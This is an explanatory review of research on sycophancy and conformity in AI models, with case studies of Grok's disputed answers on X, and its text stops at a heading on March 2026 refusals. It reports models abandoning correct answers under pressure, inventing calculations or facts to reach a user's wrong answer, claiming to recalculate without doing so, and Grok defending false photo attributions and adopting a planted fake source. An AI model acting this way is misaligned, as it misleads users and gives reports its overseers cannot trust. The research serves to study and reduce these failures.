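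Whether a model sided with the user depended more on its training when the question had no checkable answer. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy in 0.4% of conversations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%. On personal choices, such as decisions about the user's own wellbeing, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's preference 38.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models.

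Huang and Zhang used models' replies to tell whether they had re-checked an answer or simply yielded. They asked six models about the output of a simple arithmetic program and then objected. Four of the six politely worded objections prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out calculations more often, in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected. Between 84.6% and 94.1% of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer.

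Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. It changed its answer in 98% of the replies where it showed no calculations. In one of these conversations, it said it was recalculating, then gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation. An overall rate of changed answers obscures the difference between the two models because it combines Sonnet's corrections with cases where Haiku gave in to the user.

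Written working can also make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong first answer with a detailed but flawed derivation, objections that gave no reason made it abandon the answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the same answer had no derivation.

### Why do models give way?

The usual explanation starts with companies training chat models to produce the kind of answer people prefer when they compare several. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that several commercial assistants were sycophantic and traced this partly to human ratings that rewarded agreement, as Tran recounts. Yang and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that training on such ratings amplifies agreement whenever the ratings favour agreeing with users over correcting them.

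Shapira and colleagues argue that this account overstates the role of the user's approval. They think models have a general and mostly useful habit of revising answers when new information appears in a conversation, and that sycophancy occurs when models rely too heavily on an unsupported claim. To test this, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The team also switched off a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in open models, and those models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

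The grader test makes it unlikely that the models were adjusting their answers in each conversation according to whom they had to please. Training on approval ratings could still have created the habit, since a habit learned in training can persist when there is no one to please. The models were also told in both conditions that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any tendency to please. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, because models need to take in what users tell them, and preference training may have made them too ready to do so. Yang and colleagues add that a model without a verified answer of its own has little basis for disagreeing with a confident user.

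### Do the remedies also block valid corrections?

A model that never changes its answer has a loss rate and a repair rate of zero. Tests of any remedy for sycophancy therefore need to measure both rates, but many earlier studies measured only losses.

Maximum reasoning worked in the puzzle experiment because it let the models find the answer themselves. Reasoning is less reliable when it only explains an answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attached a user's wrong suggestion to questions and compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. On questions the models had answered correctly without the suggestion, reasoning cut Qwen-2.5-7B's agreement with the user from 38.3% to 8.2%, but raised that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, from 8.1% to 17.2%. Some models invented facts or made calculation errors that led to the user's answer, which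 made the concession look carefully reasoned.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested whether reasoning makes a model accept fewer valid corrections. They used 23 open models, and other AI models, not a user, applied the pressure. In subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, reasoning raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of valid corrections accepted by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it raised neither share. A model has to recall a bridge's opening date, so thinking longer without a source is unlikely to help.

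An operator can add a line to the system prompt within minutes to make a model firmer, but Hussain and Nielbo found that all five prompts they tried also made the model accept fewer valid corrections. The prompt that best preserved correct answers asked the model to reflect before answering. On a broad knowledge test, it raised the share of correct answers the model kept by 7.9 points and lowered the share of valid corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. Another prompt, written specifically to make the model decide on the merits, had the same kind of tradeoff.

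The instruction can still raise overall accuracy. If 80% of the disputed answers are right, accuracy after the challenge is about three points higher, because a gain of 7.9 points on the right answers outweighs a loss of 15.3 points on the wrong ones. If only half are right, accuracy is nearly four points lower. An operator would need to know how often objectors are right before choosing the instruction.

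Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that when a prompt warned models only about the user, they also paid less attention to reliable sources. Without any such prompt, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% of cases versus 78%), but it also adopted a trustworthy source's position less often (27% versus 98%). The position was correct in half of the cases, so adopting it less often was not always better.

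Ma and colleagues trained their four models on examples in which the model kept a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-verification test, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's loss rate by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the model's repair rate when it received valid evidence by 53.7 points. For Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before, the training raised the loss rate on all four tests.

They then trained the models on both skills together, holding firm under pressure and accepting evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's loss rate by 46.9 points and raised its repair rate by 13.5. But in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and test, the two skills did not improve together. Training appears to be able to make a model more selective, but these methods don't do so dependably, and the researchers did not try them on large commercial models.

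Looking up a source does not make a model more stubborn, but the model may find the wrong text. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence about each question they had persistently got wrong. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but at most 12% when it did not, or 16% under more generous scoring.

The best match from a simple keyword search contained the answer only about a quarter of the time. Sentences that lacked the answer led models to abandon between 22% and 70% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Tran suggests checking whether a passage contains the answer before using it, but a system that doesn't already know the answer can't do this reliably. Tran tried checking passages against the model's own answer, but this corrected few wrong answers.

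**Judging the answers side by side.** Kim and Khashabi also tested the model without a conversation, showing it both answers with their reasoning at once and asking which was more accurate. Compared with presenting the same reasoning as a user's objection, this lowered the average loss rate from 45.2% to 31.1% and the repair rate from 66.4% to 55.7%. Fewer valid corrections succeeded, but the reduction in losses was larger. The operator of a public bot could have a second copy of the model compare the disputed answers without being told which one came from the bot. GPT-4o mini did worse when it compared answers side by side, so the operator would have to test the method on the model in use.

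### From the experiments to a thread on X

Live search could make Grok better or worse than these results suggest. It might find the archive's page, but it might also return posts that repeat the disputed claim, and the Shapira experiment suggests that the model may treat a report of a lookup much like an actual lookup. Tran's search drew on documents already matched to each question. A modern search engine is better than keyword matching, but during breaking news there may be no reliable document to find.

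Time also limits re-checking. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments, for a single reply at maximum reasoning. They also gave their models no system prompt. Grok posts thousands of replies an hour, and xAI does not say how much reasoning each one gets. In its May 2025 system prompt, xAI told Grok to be sceptical and brief.

The published prompt does not make clear whether the model receives the bot's previous answer. If the model doesn't, Grok is answering a new question that contains the user's preferred date, rather than defending or abandoning an earlier answer. This is closer to the set-up Feng and colleagues used than to a dispute.

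The experiments also had no audience in the ordinary sense. Shapira and colleagues compared a user with a private grader, but on X the person who asked, the person who objects and the people reading may all want different answers. The accounting also requires a known right answer, but many claims people send to Grok are partly true or concern events that are still developing.

The most direct test would be to take real threads, change only the objection, and run each version through the complete bot, as Huang and Zhang did with models alone. Outside researchers could try this by posting matched objections from test accounts, but Grok might find the earlier versions when it searches X. xAI could run the test privately and record which pages the bot opened before it replied.

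## Do many objectors move a model more than one, and should they?

In the bridge thread, a fourth and a fifth user might join the third in insisting on 1874. Researchers use the term "conformity" for a model's tendency to move towards what most other participants say. Some conformity is sensible, since three people who have each looked up the date provide better evidence than one, but all three may have read the same wrong caption.

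Most experiments on conformity in AI models use other models as the crowd, or text that the researchers wrote and attributed to peers. They build on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which asked people to match lines by length after a group of actors had all picked the same wrong one. Asch's participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026).

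### How much does each extra voice add?

Hussain and Nielbo compared the effect of one wrong peer with that of four on 23 open models. Each model first answered every question alone. The table shows how many of the correct answers the models then changed to the peers' answer.

| What the peers said | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Short factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
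| Most gave a wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four gave it and stressed their certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four gave it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Four peers were always more persuasive than one, but not four times as persuasive. On factual recall, one peer changed 42.5% of correct answers, and adding three more raised that by 28.5 points. Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason.

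Models easily abandon correct answers to questions like the bridge one. In the recall test, four wrong peers got models to change 74.4% of correct answers that were dates and 59.8% that were people's names.

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. When four peers disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on the broad knowledge test and 34.4% on the science test.

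The effect is larger when the question is a matter of judgement. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked models whether harmless texts were unsafe, then showed them verdicts from six peers and varied how many called the text unsafe. The share of correct verdicts that flipped was about 12 percentage points higher with one such peer than with none, and it reached 96% with six. These models were small, but some commercial models also changed correct verdicts. With six wrong peers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini changed between 12% and 58% of its correct verdicts, depending on the dataset.

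The way votes are presented also affects whether a model changes its answer. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, told a model that some peers shared its answer and others preferred its second choice. When the votes came as totals or percentages, the model usually kept its answer if more peers agreed than disagreed. When they came as individual statements, it switched often only if two or fewer peers agreed with it. It also switched more when it read the opposing statements first.

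A thread on X resembles the individual statements. People who accept the bot's date have little reason to post "I agree", so the model may receive several objections and no support, even if most readers think it is right.

A crowd's past record can also matter. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models 3,299 reasoning questions along with the answers of six simulated peers. Across five large models, an average of 23.5% of correct answers were overturned when the peers unanimously gave a wrong one. This rose to 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds. The largest effect came when peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer. The models then moved away from that answer in 47.2% of the cases where they would have chosen it alone, apparently because the earlier errors had led them to discount the group's answers. A model might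 therefore reject a user's good third objection after two bad ones.

Weng and colleagues also asked models why they had conformed. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the group's influence as a reason in 160 of 254 cases, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. A bot's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it changed its answer.

### Does the effect keep growing in larger groups?

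Few of these experiments used more than seven peers, while a viral thread may have hundreds of objectors. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, studied larger groups of AI agents discussing a social norm, such as a return to the office. Sixteen of the 20 agents in each group had instructions to oppose the norm privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents voiced no opposition in the group discussion.

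YS then varied the group size for one model, GPT-4o mini, in 30 of the 100 scenarios. The conformity rate was 64.7% with 10 agents, 60.0% with 20, 55.3% with 30 and 61.2% with 40. At first sight, adding agents beyond 10 makes no difference.

The design does not support such a broad conclusion. At every group size, four in five agents privately opposed the norm, so the balance of opinion never changed. In the main experiment, only eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each round. If YS kept that rule, an agent in a group of 40 read no more messages than an agent in a group of 10. The questions also had no right answer, the instructions told opponents that they wanted to fit in, and neutral statements counted as conformity. When YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the statement that others supported the norm, the rates across the eight models were still 52% to 92%. These results show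 that AI agents often withhold an assigned opinion in a group, but not whether a fortieth objection to a factual claim would have any effect.

### Do crowds correct models as readily as they mislead them?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that many objectors do not move a model more than one does. They tested four small open models on 2,500 questions, with six simulated peers. With a mixed group of peers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. The share of correct answers abandoned rose by 47.3 percentage points, to 62.9%, when all six peers were wrong, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose by only 18.8 points, to 51.5%, when all six were right.

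Part of this contrast comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already the most popular, so making the group unanimously right was a smaller change than making it unanimously wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions models first got wrong were probably harder.

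Hussain and Nielbo found the reverse with larger models. On broad-knowledge questions, models corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when four peers were right, and abandoned about 25% of their right answers when four peers were wrong, including switches to a third answer. On factual recall, the rates were 94.3% and about 82%.

Even at these repair rates, a unanimous crowd would raise accuracy on recall questions only if fewer than about 53% of the disputed answers were right to begin with, by the same calculation as for single objectors. On broad knowledge questions, the limit would be about 70%. As with single objectors, both limits would be lower if the crowd didn't always know the right answer.

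### Does one supporter protect the bot's answer?

Asch found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If models behaved the same way, one user who wrote "No, Grok is right" would largely cancel the effect of a crowd of objectors. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this happens.

| Study | What the ally or dissenter did | Effect on conformity |
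|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo | One peer gave the right answer | Fell by 7.5 points on broad knowledge and 16.0 on recall |
| Soffer and colleagues | A peer from the majority's own group gave the right answer | No clear change |
| Soffer and colleagues | A peer from the opposing group gave the right answer | Strengthened whatever effect the majority had |
| Weng and colleagues | One of six peers broke with the others | Fell sharply for Llama3-70B, rose from 30.0% to 39.9% for Qwen2-72B |

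Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' designs. In Weng and colleagues' test, the dissenter's record in earlier rounds was the opposite of the majority's, so an ally who was right now had been wrong before. Llama and Qwen may have differed in how they responded to that record rather than to the dissent itself. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, the ally presumably replaced one of the wrong peers, so part of the benefit may come from facing fewer opponents.

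An ally may also help more by giving the right answer than by breaking the group's unanimity. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that even a dissenter with a different wrong answer reduced conformity on factual questions. Hussain and Nielbo tried a similar approach on a larger set of models and found an average benefit of only 1.5 points, which could have been chance. The approach made 14 of the 23 models worse. They conclude that disagreement without the right answer does little to keep a model from conforming.

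Soffer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and others in which one correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested. So support from a single user is not a dependable defence, at least when the supporter only casts a vote. None of these allies provided a source the model could open.

### Does it matter who the objectors are?

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine kinds of task, each time with seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no labels, 17.4% when labels described them as AI assistants like the model itself, and 11.8% when labels described them as humans. The difference between the human label and no label was not reliable. No humans took part, so this result shows only how models respond to the label "human".

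Labels that gave no information about who was likely to be right had a larger effect. When the researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the peers to "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2%. When the peers were also in Group Blue, it was 16.4%. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, and conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%.

Claimed credentials also affected conformity, which rose to 19.6% when peers were labelled "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they were labelled as lacking that credential. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that larger groups were more persuasive but that the label mattered more than the group's size, and that human experts were especially persuasive. On X, a user can claim to be an engineer or an archivist in a profile or a reply, and the model usually cannot confirm it.

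Very few experiments have put several human users into one conversation with a model, and the closest ones don't test whether several objectors move a model more than one does. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested 26 models that had to serve several users at once. Even leading models often failed to keep stable priorities when users wanted conflicting things. But the conflicts were about goals, privacy and authority, not about whether a statement was true.

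There is just as little evidence on like counts. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) found that simulated users were more likely to engage with posts that already looked popular. It did not test whether 500 likes on an objection would make a model change a factual answer. The conformity experiments make it plausible that ten real objectors would influence Grok more than one would, but they don't estimate how much more.

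### Would a panel of models resist the crowd?

An operator could ask several models to vote on a disputed answer. If their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than its members, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Hu and Qu give the formula for a panel of six in which at least four must agree. If each model has probability *p* of making a particular error, the panel makes it with probability

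15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

The panel errs 7% of the time when *p* = 0.30 but 97% of the time when *p* = 0.875, so in the second case voting makes an already likely error even more likely.

This is roughly what happened in Hu and Qu's experiment. When six peers abstained, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless texts and the panel flagged 43%. When all six called the text unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% and the panel flagged every one. The panel failed because every member had read the same misleading messages before voting. A panel of models that each looked up the bridge's date without seeing the thread would avoid this problem.

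*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. If five users each check Grok's answer with a similar chatbot, they may look like five independent objectors but share one error.

### How much should several objections count?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much objections should move a model. Suppose the bot's answer is wrong with probability 0.20, so the odds of error are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25, and a reader disputes a wrong answer with probability 0.30 and a correct one with probability 0.10. An objection is then three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so each independent objection multiplies the odds of error by three.

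One objection raises the odds to 0.75, two raise them to 2.25, and three to 6.75. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so one objection gives 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The numbers are invented, and for now the calculation leaves out readers who stay silent.

| Objections | Independent readers | Copies of one objection | Partisans who dispute right and wrong answers equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
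| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 43% | 43% | 20% |
| Two | 69% | 43% | 20% |
| Three | 87% | 43% | 20% |

In the copying column, two users repeat the first objection without checking it. They would have posted the same thing whether or not the bridge opened in 1878, so their posts add no information. In the partisan column, even the first objection adds no information, because these users dispute an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Partisans who are slightly more likely to dispute wrong answers than correct ones provide a little information. If they disputed 30% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones, three independent objections would raise the probability of error from 20% to only 30%.

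Most real objections probably fall between full independence and pure copying. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for the case where sources make numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If any two errors have correlation ρ, then *k* sources are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further sources can bring the total above two. A large crowd can therefore be weak evidence even if nobody has copied anyone else's post. It is enough that most of them learned the date from the same website.

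Agreement among objectors is also weaker evidence when the answer they agree on is an easy mistake to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) shows that a rational receiver should consider how often a source would give this particular answer in error. Suppose an objector is right half the time. If half of their errors would be "1874", hearing "1874" only doubles the odds of that date against 1878. If one error in a hundred would be "1874", hearing it multiplies those odds by a hundred. The wrong caption in the bridge thread says 1874, so readers are likely to repeat that error. An objector who gave a date found nowhere in the thread would deserve more attention.

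### Do models weigh the evidence this way?

Shao and colleagues tested four current models on problems where they could calculate the exact answer. Each problem gave six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt included the correlation between reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports at a correlation of zero, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6 and one when they were exact copies.

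Telling models to count each source once, as a remedy for repetition, made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, although they followed the rule in all 744 problems. The accuracy they lost almost exactly matched the error that the rule itself introduces, which implies that their answers without the instruction were nearly perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also became less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies. An operator who told Grok to ignore repeated objections could similarly make it discard real evidence.

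The strongest models can combine independent reports correctly when they are told how reliable the reports are. A thread on X doesn't provide that information, and nobody knows what share of correct answers a particular objector would dispute.

Models also tend to give too little weight to what they believed beforehand when answering ordinary questions. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's original preference between two answers remained after someone suggested one of them. A Bayesian would multiply the original odds by the strength of the new evidence. On arithmetic problems, the models behaved as though they had first raised the original odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65, which pulls the odds towards even.

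If the same pattern held for the bridge, it would make one objection too persuasive. With a 20% chance of error, the odds in favour of 1878 start at 4 to 1. Raising them to those powers reduces them to between 1.3 and 2.5 to 1. If 1874 is the only alternative, an objection that triples its odds then raises the probability of error to between 55% and 69%, when it should be 43%. The model would switch to 1874 even though 1878 was still more likely. Kawada and Kellis also found that repeated suggestions had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. So a model may react too strongly to the first objector and then less to each later one.

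Having a model check a suggested answer doesn't always stop it from adopting a wrong one. In some of Kawada and Kellis's logic tasks, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to give their own.

### When do crowds of people judge well?

The value of a crowd also depends on how it forms. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate news articles from their headlines and opening sentences, and compared their ratings with those of professional fact-checkers who had researched the full articles. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

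These conditions are quite different from those in a reply thread. The researchers chose which articles people rated, collected a rating from everyone and balanced the political parties. Participants also couldn't see each other's ratings. In a thread, people decide whether to reply, and they can read earlier objections first.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students estimated quantities such as the length of a border, some of whom could revise their estimates after seeing other students' answers. The estimates moved closer together and participants became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. An observer who saw only the final estimates would have taken the agreement as strong evidence, although much of it came from imitation.

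Later work found that discussion can also help. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), people revised their estimates in online networks. Groups became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because people with worse estimates tended to revise more. When one person was much better connected than the rest, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate. A thread on X is closer to the unequal network, since replies from prominent accounts usually get more attention.

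Visible votes can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single artificial upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. The number of likes on an objection therefore partly reflects how popular it looked at the start.

### What can a model infer from the people who spoke?

Readers who stay silent also provide evidence. In the Bayesian example, a reader stays silent with probability 0.70 if the answer is wrong and 0.90 if it is right, so each silent reader multiplies the odds of error by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The probability of error is 87% if all three of three readers object, but 9% if three of 20 do. On average, about two of 20 readers would object to a right answer and six to a wrong one, so three objections suggest that the answer is right.

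On X, most people who see a post never reply, so one person's silence is much weaker evidence. If 0.3% of viewers dispute a wrong answer and 0.1% dispute a right one, an objection still triples the odds that the answer is wrong, but the strength of three independent objections as evidence depends on how many people saw the answer.

| Views | Probability of error after three independent objections |
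|---|---|
| 20 | 87% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 11% |

Silence from other readers barely matters for a typical Grok reply, which Mei and colleagues found had about 20 views, but it matters a great deal for a widely seen one, where getting only three objections could even be a sign that the reply is right. xAI's published prompt from May 2025 has no separate field for the number of views, so the model may be unable to tell whether a reply was widely seen.

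Even an exact view count would not be enough, because a view does not mean that someone read the answer or knew anything about bridges. Some readers can't object because the author has restricted replies, and others may stay silent because someone has already made their point. The rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would also vary by subject. A wrong date for a bridge may attract no objections, while a correct statement about an election may attract hundreds. Being questioned is also weak evidence of error, since Wack and Warren found that when users asked Grok to check posts, it judged them true about as often as false.

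The content of the objections is more useful to a model than their number. The model can compare whether ten users give the same date, whether they use the same words, and whether their links lead to one page or to several separate records. It can also open those records and check the date. The thread doesn't show how many silent readers accepted the answer, or whether ten people who give no source reached their view independently. An operator could reasonably use the number of objections to decide when the bot should search again, but base any change to the answer on what the search finds.

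## What has Grok done when users disputed its answers on X?

People who have watched Grok argue on X mostly say that it holds its position, although the experiments suggest that it would often give way when users object. The only systematic observation so far comes from Mei and colleagues, two of whom read 1,002 interactions in their full threads. They saw little sycophancy. Grok frequently defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts" and then explained those facts again. When it accepted that it was wrong, it apologised and changed its position. If the dispute arose because Grok didn't know about a recent event, it sometimes found newer information on the web.

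The team read these threads to describe the roles Grok plays, so they did not count how often it kept or changed an answer, or assess whether it was right to. The apologies are also hard to interpret. In one example, Grok changed its view because it had relied on a source it came to see as biased. This was re-verification if a user had shown that the source got the facts wrong, but yielding if the user had only called the source biased. The sample covered every kind of use, so debates probably made up only about a tenth of it.

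Journalists and fact-checkers have described individual disputes in more detail. They established the right answer themselves and often recorded what the objectors offered as evidence.

### June 2025: different answers to the same question

On 9 June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Grok linked them to the US evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) found no trace of either photograph online before 9 June, when the San Francisco Chronicle published them. However, Grok told another user that the photographs were real and cited the Chronicle, according to the news site Daily Dot.

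Tuquero does not describe any reply from Grok to an objector. One person who had posted a similar false analysis from OpenAI's ChatGPT did correct herself. She ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's article and wrote that the photographs were clearly not from Afghanistan.

Later that month, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The user who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged readers to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him. Users tagged Grok 353 times about the video and received 312 replies, which DFRLab compared. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies accepted that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the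 same minute. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

This variation makes it hard to tell whether an objection has worked. If a third of Grok's replies are wrong at random, a user who gets a wrong one and asks again has about a two-in-three chance of getting a correct one, so an objection would often seem to work even if it had no effect. Huang and Zhang could subtract such chance changes in their experiments, but nobody can rerun an old thread on X without the objection.

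The Community Note had a clearer effect. The earliest screenshot of it dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, though some later replies still described the footage as real.

### July and August 2025: corrections that wore off

On 27 July 2025, a post with a photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza drew millions of views. Grok told users that she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014. But Abdel Kareem Hana had taken the photograph in Gaza City on 26 July 2025 for the Associated Press (AP). Users objected and added context notes. On 28 July, Grok posted that it had checked AP's archives and that the photograph was genuine and current. About 30 hours later, it again claimed that the girl was Yazidi (Dirga, 2025, *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about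 Gaza girl photo*).

Dirga found that the Reuters photographer Grok credited did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014. One of those pictures shows a girl of similar age and appearance, but none matches the Gaza photograph. Each new request may have led Grok back to the same resemblance. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected that xAI's system prompt had contributed, through a line that instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". He also said it was difficult to know what Grok was doing.

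A few days later, Grok made a similar mistake about a photograph by Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP. It shows Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City on 2 August. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), AFP's own account published by Arab News, quotes Grok's reply to a challenge: "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." Grok eventually admitted the error, but the next day it told other users that the photograph was from Yemen. AFP does not report what evidence the objectors gave or how long Grok took to admit the error.

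In July, Grok had already misidentified another of al-Qattaa's photographs of a starving child in Gaza as taken in Yemen in 2016. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok gave the same false place and year for AP photographs that US senator Bernie Sanders had shared. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph of Mariam in Yemen, so a user who asked it for a second opinion could have received false confirmation. Correcting Grok's answer about one photograph would not fix a tendency to associate any starving child with Yemen. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot does not change its training data.

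Corrections in a thread also don't reach people who have copied the first answer. Dirga and Atkinson both found Grok's false claims on Facebook. In France, people accused the legislator Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation by posting the photograph of Mariam.

Grok handled one dispute from this period well. A video from the Indian city of Jammu showed a driver hitting a man on a scooter, then coming back to hit him again. On 28 July, Grok placed the incident in Bhadohi, Uttar Pradesh. A journalist from the fact-checking site Alt News replied that it had happened in Jammu and shared a police statement. The same day, Grok thanked the journalist, wrote "Verified" and gave the correct location, along with the date, the criminal charge and the state of the investigation. It may have found these details in the police statement or in a new search. Alt News does not report what Grok told the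 next person who asked about the video.

### October and December 2025: false sources

On 18 October 2025, the US news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd in Boston at one of the nationwide "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. An AI note writer, an automated account that proposes Community Notes for human contributors to rate, drafted a note claiming the footage was from 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them and later deleted it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

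Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was from 2017. The Alaska Current (2025) quotes the BBC's verification team, which concluded that Grok appeared to have taken the claim from the draft note. The draft included three links about protests in 2017, but none supported the claim. PolitiFact (2025) also found Grok replies that repeated the draft, and confirmed that five local television stations had shown similar footage during live coverage of the protest. Grok's answer probably matched the draft because one had copied the other, so a user who compared them would have found no independent evidence.

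Grok gave the right year two days after its false answers, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, which does not connect the change to any particular objection. The AI note writer also acknowledged its mistake and posted a screenshot of its incorrect draft.

In December, Grok abandoned a correct answer because of a false source. Gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney on the 14th, and a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. A website registered that day published an article crediting an invented man called Edward Crabtree. Indicator noted that the site's address imitated that of a real Australian news outlet.

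Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reconstructed how the false name reached Grok. A user asked for the "real name" of the hero, and Grok correctly answered that it was al-Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the contents of the false article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman. It also wrote that the attack had killed four people, when it had killed 15. Grok apparently accepted this apparent evidence without checking where it came from, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that a user's report of a lookup can shift a model's answer nearly as much as a real lookup. Other users also tried to feed Grok false information about the attack, with mixed success.

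After users repeatedly corrected it, Grok named al-Ahmed more often but still occasionally named Crabtree. It also corrected at least one reply that had mistaken a video of the shooting for cyclone footage, according to ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting*. In another reply, it described the video of al-Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that users added a note calling this reply misleading. Notes can therefore appear under Grok's answers as well as under the posts it is asked about.

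### March 2026: refusals during a war

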